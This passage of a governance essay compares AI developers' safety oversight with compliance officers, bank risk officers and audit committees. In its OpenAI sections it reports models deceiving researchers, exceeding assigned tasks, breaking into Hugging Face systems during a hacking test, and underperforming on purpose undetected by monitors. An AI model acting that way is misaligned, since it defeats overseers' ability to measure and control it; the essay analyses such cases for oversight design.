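Under this rule, a chief executive who wanted to dismiss the officer over the skipped test would have to explain his reasons to the independent directors, who could ask for her account. She would still have no power to stop the launch. He could also make her job harder without dismissing her, for example by leaving her out of meetings or denying her requests for staff, since the rule gives the board control of her pay but does not mention her budget.

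The SEC's rule also relies on an external legal standard, which AI developers mostly lack. The board must approve the fund's compliance policies and find that they are reasonably designed to prevent violations of federal securities law. If the adviser persuades the board to loosen a policy, the officer can still measure the new version against the law. An officer at an AI developer might have complete job security but nothing left to enforce if the company amended its framework to drop the biology test.

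### Facebook and the European platforms

Regulators have already imposed versions of these protections on technology companies. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta, for $5 billion, and a court approved the settlement order in April 2020. For 20 years, the company must have a privacy committee of independent directors and must designate compliance officers to run its privacy programme. The committee approves the officers' appointment, and only the committee can remove them. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, but he cannot remove a committee member alone because removal requires a supermajority. He and the officers must also certify compliance to the FTC.

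The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. One of the dissenters, Rohit Chopra, argued that the order let Facebook decide how much information to collect about people and what to do with it, as long as it recorded its decisions. Frontier developers pose the same problem. The officers are well protected, but they administer a programme that the company designs within fairly loose requirements.

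In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the order, and said the independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta disputed the allegations. This is weak evidence against the design, since nobody knows how the programme would have fared without protected officers, but it does show that having them was not enough to satisfy the regulator.

Meta, which also trains frontier models, already employs officers whom its chief executive cannot dismiss. But these officers are responsible for personal data, so a skipped biology test on a model would normally fall outside their remit.

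Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations, with enough authority, standing and resources. The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and can warn it about risks. The company cannot remove the head without that body's prior approval, and it must give the head's name to the European Commission.

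This protects the officer less than Rule 38a-1 does, because the management body may include the chief executive and the Act does not require a separate majority of independent directors. But her job is closer to that of an AI compliance officer. Platforms must themselves assess the "systemic risks" their services create, such as harm to elections or children, and choose measures to reduce them. The officer must make sure that the company identifies and reports all of these risks and takes reasonable measures against them. She therefore relies largely on the company's judgements about itself, but the Act names the kinds of risk, outside auditors review the result, and the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

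Google, Meta and the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, all have services covered by the Act. Having a compliance officer does not guarantee compliance, since the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking other parts of the Act. But three frontier developers or their sister companies must already have such an officer, and they could extend the officer's remit to dangerous model capabilities.

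### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The closest equivalent at a frontier developer is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. According to Williams and Freund, the company promised the post in the first version of its safety policy. The online profile *Jared Kaplan* still lists Kaplan, the chief science officer and one of seven co-founders, as the officer.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, gives Kaplan powers that few compliance officers have. He approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and monitors whether enough resources go to implementing it. He also receives reports of breaches, proposes changes to the policy and makes "judgment calls" about what it means. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every few months, and Kaplan and the chief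 executive decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

If a report needs both men's approval, Kaplan seems to have a veto, though the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. In the case of the skipped test, he could refuse to approve the launch, which a fund's compliance officer could not do. Because he interprets the policy, he could also decide that the earlier test met the requirement. He would make either decision with little independence from the people who want the launch.

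The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who sets his pay, whom he reports to or who can remove him. At most companies the chief executive or the board would make those decisions, but Kaplan has a share in choosing some of the Anthropic directors who might one day have to judge his work. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust is intended to be an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders' own company holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Kaplan and the other six founders are its initial members. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees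 together can overrule the trust.

Kaplan is probably harder to dismiss than most compliance officers because he is a founder. A hired professional in the same post would not have that protection. Anthropic could easily fix this by requiring the directors elected by the trust to approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal, as Rule 38a-1 requires of independent directors. Resolving the conflict between holding this post and running research would take a separate rule about what other posts the officer can hold.

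Other parts of the policy give staff and directors some check on him. Employees can report a possible breach to at least one executive who does not work under him, and at least one director receives any report about his conduct. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including those the company could not substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

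Anthropic's written commitments to internal review of its Risk Reports have become weaker. In the February 2026 version of the policy, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would look for flaws in each report. In the July version, it promises to seek comprehensive internal feedback but no longer promises that the reviewers will be separate. It also promised in February to share the unredacted report with regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share that report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. The company may still use separate reviewers, and 200 readers might notice more than a few would. But those readers have less of a duty to press a concern than reviewers assigned to find flaws.

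The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with the others:

| Arrangement | Line to the board | Posts the officer cannot hold | Who can remove the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing Guidelines | Direct access | None named | No rule |
| Health-care integrity agreement | Reports to chief executive and board | General counsel, finance chief | The company, which must notify the government |
| Rule 38a-1 | Annual report and separate meeting with independent directors | None named | The board, with a majority of independent directors |
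| Facebook order | Oversight by the privacy committee | None named | The privacy committee |
| Article 41 | Reports directly to the management body | Operational posts | The company, with the management body's approval |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Reports and quarterly updates | None named (he is also chief science officer) | Not specified |

Other developers mostly give this work to committees or to managers responsible for a particular risk. OpenAI has a chief compliance officer, but its Safety Advisory Group does the main review of a model. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind named several internal councils that would review its response when a model neared a dangerous capability. Meta's framework of the same year left the judgement to senior decision-makers. xAI planned to designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, which is a first-line role. A committee is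 harder to intimidate than one person but easier to dissolve, and no single member has to answer for its mistakes.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says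 the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have a duty to inform an outside evaluator and still send it something the company's rules forbid. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the messages and the policies.

None of the protections above would clearly have applied, because they cover a compliance officer and these were researchers. If OpenAI had extended them to its safety staff, each would have changed something different:

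- With direct access to the board, the researchers could have put their side to directors before the company acted, but the directors would have had no duty to intervene.
- With a compliance officer outside the legal and research departments, someone with less interest in the result could have run the investigation or reviewed its findings.
- If dismissal had required the approval of independent directors, OpenAI would have had to show them its evidence. They might well have agreed with the company, but staff would have had more reason to trust the decision.
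- A ban on coercing or improperly influencing checkers, like the one in Rule 38a-1, would have given a regulator a reason to examine the case, if a regulator had such a rule to enforce.

OpenAI might have prevented the dispute more simply by setting out in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator, in what form and with whose permission. If it did have such a document, publishing the relevant part would now help outsiders judge the dismissals.

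Some safety researchers handle information that could help attackers or competitors, and a company must be able to act quickly against anyone who leaks it. Giving every researcher full protection from dismissal would make that harder. A developer could suspend a researcher's access immediately but require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone whose job includes reporting problems to outsiders. Management would still make most employment decisions. Whistleblower law may also protect such employees, though on different grounds.

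### Cosmetic compliance

All of this assumes that compliance officers reduce wrongdoing. Kimberly Krawiec disputed that in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures deter misconduct, and that they may largely be window dressing that makes a company look respectable and reduces its legal liability. Courts and prosecutors can see whether a company has a code, a training course and a compliance officer, but it is much harder for them to see whether these work. If the law reduces liability for companies that have them, companies will adopt them whether or not they work. This harms the public, because companies spend money on structures that do little and the reduced liability weakens the law's deterrent effect.

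Krawiec blamed part of this on the way companies, their lawyers and compliance consultants help fill the gaps in vague laws, since each has an interest in the result. Frontier developers fill many more gaps than the companies she had in mind, because they also set the thresholds and decide what counts as an adequate test.

Most of the evidence concerns whole compliance programmes, and few studies isolate the effect of the officer. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared the programmes of large US companies with their workplace-safety violations and found no sign that the programmes reduced them. *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006) surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law and found that many had put compliance systems in place only partly and half-heartedly.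 Because the businesses described their own behaviour, the survey may overstate how fully they had adopted these systems.

Defenders of compliance programmes can cite Boozang and Glynn, who report that programmes built around values and backed by rules are consistently associated with more willingness to report misconduct and less observed misconduct. These are correlations, and a company with honest managers may be more likely to choose such a programme.

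A study of general counsel gives stronger support for one power, the power to approve specific acts. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, examined company policies on when executives may trade their own company's shares. Many policies limited trading to certain periods, but executives often broke those limits and profited. Their profits were substantially lower where the general counsel had to approve each trade. Companies that require approval may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that requiring approval for a specific act can achieve more than a written rule alone, even when the approver is the general counsel, whom critics consider too conflicted to oversee compliance.

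This finding favours the approval power of Anthropic's officer, but model approvals are harder to check than share trade approvals. A general counsel who approves share trades applies insider trading law, and researchers can later measure the profits from those trades. A safety officer who approves a model applies the company's own threshold, and if she interprets it leniently, there may be no evidence of that until something goes wrong.

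Prosecutors have a partial answer to Krawiec. Under their guidance, they look beyond the organisation chart and ask how often compliance staff leave, how the company responded when staff raised concerns, and whether those concerns ever led it to stop or change a deal. But they usually ask only after a suspected crime, when the damage is done. An AI developer could answer the last question every year by publishing how many launches its safety officer had delayed or changed, and why.

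## Bank chief risk officers: risk limits and the power to stop

A bank's chief risk officer asks how much the bank could lose and whether its board agreed to risk that much, while a compliance officer asks whether anyone has broken a rule. Much of the chief risk officer's power comes from numerical limits that the board approved before anyone knew which trade or loan might exceed them.

### From the board's appetite to a trader's limit

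The process starts with the board's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it will let the bank take. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, and its directors decide that even a severe recession should not cost it more than $3 billion. Management and the risk officer divide this loss limit among the bank's businesses. Mortgages might get $1.2 billion, company loans $1 billion and trading $500 million, leaving $300 million as a margin.

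A trader can't easily act on a figure about recessions, so the risk staff convert it into limits they can check every evening. Many of these limits use value at risk, an estimate of the loss a desk should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. One desk, for example, has a limit of $20 million. On Tuesday evening the risk staff use the bank's own records of the desk's positions to calculate its value at risk, and the result is $23 million.

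They tell the head of the desk and the head of trading. The desk can sell until the figure falls below $20 million, or it can ask for a temporary increase. In this bank, the risk officer can approve an extra $5 million for a week, and the chief executive must approve a larger increase. Anything that threatens the $500 million total goes to the board's risk committee. Whoever approves an increase signs for it and gives a reason, so internal auditors can later count how many temporary increases became permanent.

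The risk officer rarely has to forbid anything, because a desk that exceeds its limit must cut its position unless someone with the right authority makes an exception. Delay and indecision therefore reduce risk.

Risk staff can also test their measure against actual losses. If the model is accurate, a desk should lose more than its value at risk on two or three of every 250 trading days. Ten such days suggest that the model underestimates risk. The backtesting scheme in the international Basel capital rules then places the model in a "red zone", and the bank has to hold more capital against its trading.

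As with lending, outsiders constrain the limits a bank sets for itself. Regulators set the minimum capital a bank must hold for the risks it takes, so a board that doubled its risk appetite to $6 billion might have to raise capital first. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests on large banks, in which it chooses a hypothetical recession and estimates the losses. Government examiners work inside the largest banks all year and can ask to see the record of limit breaches.

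### What regulators require, and what they have cut

The Federal Reserve's main rule on risk officers covers bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. Section 252.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires a board risk committee whose "sole and exclusive function" is to take responsibility for the group's risk policies and oversee how management applies them. The committee reports directly to the board and must receive a report from the chief risk officer at least quarterly.

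The chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive. A parallel section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), for somewhat smaller holding companies, requires the same. It also requires the company to pay her in a way consistent with her assessing its risks objectively, and makes her responsible for reporting emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee.

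A bank's chief risk officer works for the chief executive, which gets her into the meetings where executives plan new business. She also reports to the board's risk committee, so directors have a source of information besides the chief executive.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives more detail in its 2014 "heightened standards". A bank under these standards needs a written statement of its risk appetite, limits for its businesses, and a procedure for breaches that covers when to tell the OCC. The board or one of its committees approves the whole risk framework and any significant change to it (OCC, 2025). Business units must report on their limits to the independent risk staff at least quarterly, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2014).

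Two parts of the OCC's standards would matter especially at an AI developer. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, pay and removal of the head of risk. The risk staff should also tell the board whenever their assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's, so nobody has to decide whether a disagreement is serious enough to report.

Neither regulator gives the risk officer a veto over the chief executive. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance come a little closer. They allow for a head of risk who can veto decisions made below the top management body, in which case the bank should specify what the veto covers and how the business can appeal.

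American regulators have recently been reducing these requirements. In December 2025 the OCC proposed applying its heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight*. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* counts organisations instead and reports a fall from 31 to five. The counts probably differ because some groups own several banks. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex or unusually risky.

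ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the OCC also finalised the repeal of its recovery planning guidelines for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, proposed new governance standards in 2023, arguing that banks with poor governance and risk management had been more likely to fail in 2008 and in 2023. It withdrew the proposal in March 2025.

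The OCC's argument deserves some weight. It considers its own standards extremely prescriptive, and says boards and examiners have spent time on policies and documents instead of the risks most likely to make a bank fail. But a bank exempt from the heightened standards still has to meet capital requirements, and examiners can still look at its loans. An American AI developer has no equivalent of capital requirements, and most of what outsiders can check is its process, so the case for relaxing process rules is weaker for AI developers.

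### Do risk officers make banks safer?

The best evidence for strong risk officers comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), which built an index of the strength of risk management at about 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was an executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a large fraction of the chief executive's pay. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee was experienced and active.

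Banks that scored high before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. The study measures tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a high score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid examined whom the chief risk officer reported to at a few hundred US banks. Banks where the risk officer reported directly to the board instead of the chief executive saw their shares fall less in the crisis, and their return on equity held up better. More familiar signs of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

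*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) followed 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks increased their holdings of new, complex and risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. The paper offers two explanations. Risk officers aimed to raise returns for a given amount of measured risk, and the new derivatives looked good by that standard. Trading managers may also have policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk.

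None of these researchers could assign risk officers to banks at random. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad mortgages, so researchers could mistake the board's caution for the officer's influence. Banks may also have hired risk officers because they already planned to expand into derivatives, which could explain the derivatives result. Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for its permanent characteristics, but not for a change of strategy in the same year as the appointment.

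The crisis results are also limited because the banks all went through the same shock, which came mostly from American housing. Hundreds of banks hit by one shock provide less independent evidence than hundreds of separate cases would. Risk officers who did well in 2008 might have missed a different danger.

The studies may conflict less than they seem to. Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank had a risk officer at all, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index rises mostly with the officer's rank and pay and the quality of the supporting committee. A strong officer could restrain people, while a weak one might only reassure them. No study here tests this explanation directly, but it fits both results and suggests that an AI developer that creates the post without giving it standing could end up worse off than before.

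These researchers measured share prices, returns and derivatives, which mostly concern a bank's own losses. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would harm people outside the company, and a risk officer might protect shareholders well without preventing that harm.

### MF Global and Silicon Valley Bank

MF Global was a New York broker, not a bank, but it had a chief risk officer and a board that set risk limits. In 2010 Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became its chief executive and began buying the debt of troubled European governments with borrowed money. Michael Roseman, the risk officer, warned that the firm might run out of cash if lenders demanded more collateral. The board heard his concerns but raised the limit on these holdings to $4.75 billion late that year.

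The firm replaced Roseman in early 2011. He later told Congress that he thought his views on the European bonds were part of the reason. His successor reported to the chief operating officer. By October the position had reached $6.3 billion, several times the firm's equity. Lenders and clients lost confidence, and MF Global filed for bankruptcy on October 31.

Roseman had a risk limit to cite and access to the board, but neither saved MF Global. The board had the power to raise the limit, and it sided with the firm's famous chief executive over Roseman's warning. A bank supervisor might have insisted on more capital as the position grew. Brokers had capital rules too, but MF Global had structured the trades so that the usual measures missed much of the risk.

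Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022 and failed in March 2023. It had taken deposits that technology companies could withdraw at any time and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its board had set a limit on how much the bank's value could fall if rates rose by a given amount, but the bank had breached that limit repeatedly since 2017.

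According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, managers at Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption in their interest-rate risk model in April 2022. They assumed that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer, which made the deposits a better match for the bank's long-term bonds. This lowered the measured risk, though the bank held the same bonds and deposits. The review found little support for the change, since the deposits were recent and rising rates usually make depositors withdraw sooner. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion.

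The chief risk officer also gave up the role in April 2022, and her successor did not start until January 2023. The Federal Reserve's rule required the bank's parent to have a chief risk officer, but it had none for about eight months, while interest rates rose faster than they had in decades. A risk officer might not have saved the bank, since the breaches began while one was in post. Examiners had also found many of the weaknesses, and the review blamed the examiners for not forcing the bank to fix them quickly enough.

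MF Global's board raised the firm's risk limit. Silicon Valley Bank didn't need a higher limit because its managers could change how they measured the risk. JPMorgan Chase had done much the same in 2012, when a new model roughly halved the measured risk of a derivatives portfolio that went on to lose billions. An AI developer can also raise its own thresholds or change how it measures risk against them.

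### Who decides on a release

The *Preparedness Framework* gives OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group little formal power. The group makes recommendations, and leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". The group has the final say only on whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. The board can reverse leadership's decisions.

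A bank's risk officer usually can't overrule the chief executive either. But the chief executive works within a risk appetite that the board approved, and at a bank under the OCC's standards, the board should hear about it when the risk staff disagree with him. OpenAI's chief executive can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, as long as he judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. The *Preparedness Framework* does not require recommendations he rejects to go to the board automatically.

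Anthropic comes closest to giving someone below the chief executive a veto, because its Responsible Scaling Officer also approves releases. It is less clear when such a decision would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions.

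Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level goes on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The framework formally lets the body block general release, but how effective that power is depends on who sits on the body and whether the chief executive can overrule it. The framework does not settle either question.

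| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides on release | Can anyone below the chief executive block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his designate | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and staff | That officer and the chief executive together | Apparently the officer |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal councils | An internal governance body approves the safety case | Possibly that body |
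| Meta (2025) | Internal experts | Senior decision-makers | No clear rule |
| Microsoft (2025) | Evaluation staff | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Those executives, if the chief executive leaves it to them |

OpenAI has given its staff more power to stop training than to stop a release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company then expanded the automated monitoring of its models during training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the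 activity".

This resembles the trading desk's limit more closely than anything in OpenAI's release process. People without the chief executive's authority can stop the work, and they are supposed to do so if they are unsure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. There is no equivalent rule for stopping a launch, where an unsure advisory group can ask for more tests but leadership can go ahead without them.

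### A shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

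This is evidence that an advisory process can stop a product. OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be much better at working without human help. The loss was smaller than it might have been, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models the week before. In November it published a safety report for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The episode is weaker evidence of who holds the power. If the safety staff objected and leadership agreed with them, leadership still made the decision. Only a disagreement between them would test the safety staff's authority.

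It is also unclear which limit the model broke, because the 2025 framework sets no threshold for deception. The closest it comes is suggesting that OpenAI could show a model's safeguards are adequate partly by finding "sufficiently minimal indications" of deceptive behaviour. To its credit, OpenAI applied a stricter standard than its published thresholds required, but outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether the next model had to meet the same standard.

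### The first "Critical" model

The framework had already faced a harder test with GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

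OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Astra went on general release two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether it kept this rule depends on how one reads "halt". On a lenient reading, OpenAI complied, because it paused the riskiest work, specified the safeguards and then resumed. A strict reading would have required all development to stop, but smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls. OpenAI could add that in early August it had not yet concluded that the model was Critical.

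The lenient reading is reasonable, but it exposes a gap in the rule. The 2025 framework described safeguards for High models and left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it still described the update as future work. It therefore decided which safeguards would be sufficient while a valuable model was waiting, then judged that the model met that standard. This is like a bank setting a trading limit after the trader has bought the bonds.

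OpenAI did delay research, add monitoring and, at first, restrict the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted this restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. But the framework did not require anyone outside management to agree that the new safeguards met a Critical standard before training resumed.

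### Why a dangerous capability is harder to limit than a loss

A bank can measure most of its risks in dollars and add them up. There is no common unit for the risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological virus and the risk that it helps with a cyberattack, so a developer's board can't set a total risk limit and divide it among teams. It has to set a separate threshold for each danger, usually in words.

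Test scores only partly replace the missing numbers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but a perfect score sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

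Even careful tests of an AI model show only what the tester managed to get it to do, whereas a bank's records show what it owns, although the value may be uncertain. A user with better tools or more patience may get more from the model, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on its capabilities.

Safeguards have the opposite problem, because a good test result may overstate how well they work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, the test requests were deliberately hard, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model's refusals. Still, the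 right limit depends on how often attackers try and what the other safeguards catch, which the refusal rate does not measure.

A test with no failures also leaves doubt. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. If a model makes no such attempt in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

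Traders sometimes hide losses, but the bonds they hold don't react to a risk officer's scrutiny. An AI model may, which would affect the measurement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. Still, a company can rely on a capability limit only as far as it is confident that the model was trying during the tests.

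Backtesting is the hardest bank practice for AI developers to replace. A trading desk produces a result every day, so a bad risk model shows up within about a year. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer can't wait for ten such harms to learn that its threshold was too high. It can learn from smaller incidents, as OpenAI did from the Hugging Face incident, but these are few and may not resemble a catastrophe.

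A developer can still set firm limits on things it can count. Its board could set a maximum share of training runs that go unmonitored (perhaps zero), a deadline for answering alerts, and a minimum number of days between the last safety test and a launch. The board could also let a risk officer delay any launch that breaks one of these limits until a board committee meets. A model that meets every limit might still be dangerous, but staff would know when they had broken one, and the answer wouldn't depend on how the chief executive interpreted a vague word like "sufficiently".

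## Independent board committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

MF Global's risk officer warned the board, but the directors sided with the chief executive and raised the limit. With the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress tried to give every listed company a few directors who would be harder for executives to win over, at least on accounting questions. These directors form the audit committee.

### What the law requires

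Section 301 of the Act directed the SEC to stop stock exchanges from listing any company whose audit committee fails certain standards. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* did this in 2003 by creating Rule 10A-3. A company that breaks the rule gets a chance to fix the problem before it risks losing its listing. Mondaq explains that a company can't avoid the rule by having no audit committee, because the whole board then counts as the committee and every director has to qualify.

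eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* sets two tests of independence for committee members. The first bars a member from accepting any consulting, advisory or similar fee from the company, apart from pay for serving on the board. This ban applies to fees of any size, including those paid to the member's spouse or to a law firm in which the member is a partner. The second test bars a member from being an "affiliate", roughly someone who controls the company or helps run a business that does. A director who isn't an executive and owns no more than 10% of the voting shares is presumed to pass the second test. Because the tests cover only money and control, a close friend of the chief executive could pass both.

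The committee's main power is over the outside auditor. For example, a company may have shipped $100 million of equipment to customers who can still return some of it. The finance chief wants to report all $100 million as revenue this year, but the auditor thinks $30 million should wait. If the finance chief hires the auditor and negotiates its fee, the auditor has a reason to give in. Rule 10A-3 makes the committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements like this one.

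The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company has to pay for them, for the auditor and for the committee's ordinary expenses, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. This prevents an executive from ending an inquiry by refusing to fund it, a protection that a mutual fund's compliance officer doesn't have.

Audit committee members also need to understand what the auditor tells them. Section 407 requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if not, to explain why. The SEC defines this as someone who understands accounting principles, can judge how a company applies them to estimates and reserves, and knows how internal controls work. The SEC widened its original proposal to include people who had only supervised accountants, so many former chief executives qualify.

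The New York Stock Exchange also requires the committee to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. An auditor is unlikely to call the finance chief's estimates careless in front of him, and if she asks to speak to the committee privately, he will know that something is wrong. Holding a private session at every regular meeting avoids alerting him, because it happens whether or not she has anything to report.

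### Enron's committee

Enron's audit committee had many of these features before the law required them. Its members were all outside directors, and its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school.

A Senate subcommittee reported on Enron's board in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). One member of the audit committee, John Wakeham, had a consulting contract with Enron that paid him $72,000 in 2000. Another ran a cancer hospital to which Enron and its chairman had given hundreds of thousands of dollars. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work.

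Andersen told Enron's audit committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting pushed the limits of what was acceptable. The directors did not ask for a second opinion or insist on a more cautious approach. Two years later, Andersen's partners debated whether to keep Enron as a client. They met the committee a week afterwards and, according to its members, raised no such doubts, even when Enron's managers were out of the room.

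Rule 10A-3 would have disqualified Wakeham. It would probably not have disqualified the hospital president, since a donation to a hospital is not a fee for professional services. The private meeting failed because Andersen had a lot of money to lose, which is a good argument for letting the committee control the auditor's appointment and fees. The rule does not address directors who hear a warning and do nothing.

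### Independence or expertise?

Researchers have had trouble showing that full independence helps. Klein (2002), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, used 692 yearly observations of large US companies from the early 1990s to measure how far each company's profits rested on accounting estimates that its business did not explain, which can be a sign of manipulation. Profits rested less on such estimates when most of the audit committee was independent. She found no significant further reduction when every member was independent, as the law now requires.

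*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 US companies that had corrected their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 similar companies that had not. The audit committee's independence made no measurable difference to the likelihood of a correction. Corrections were less likely if the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise, and more likely if the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

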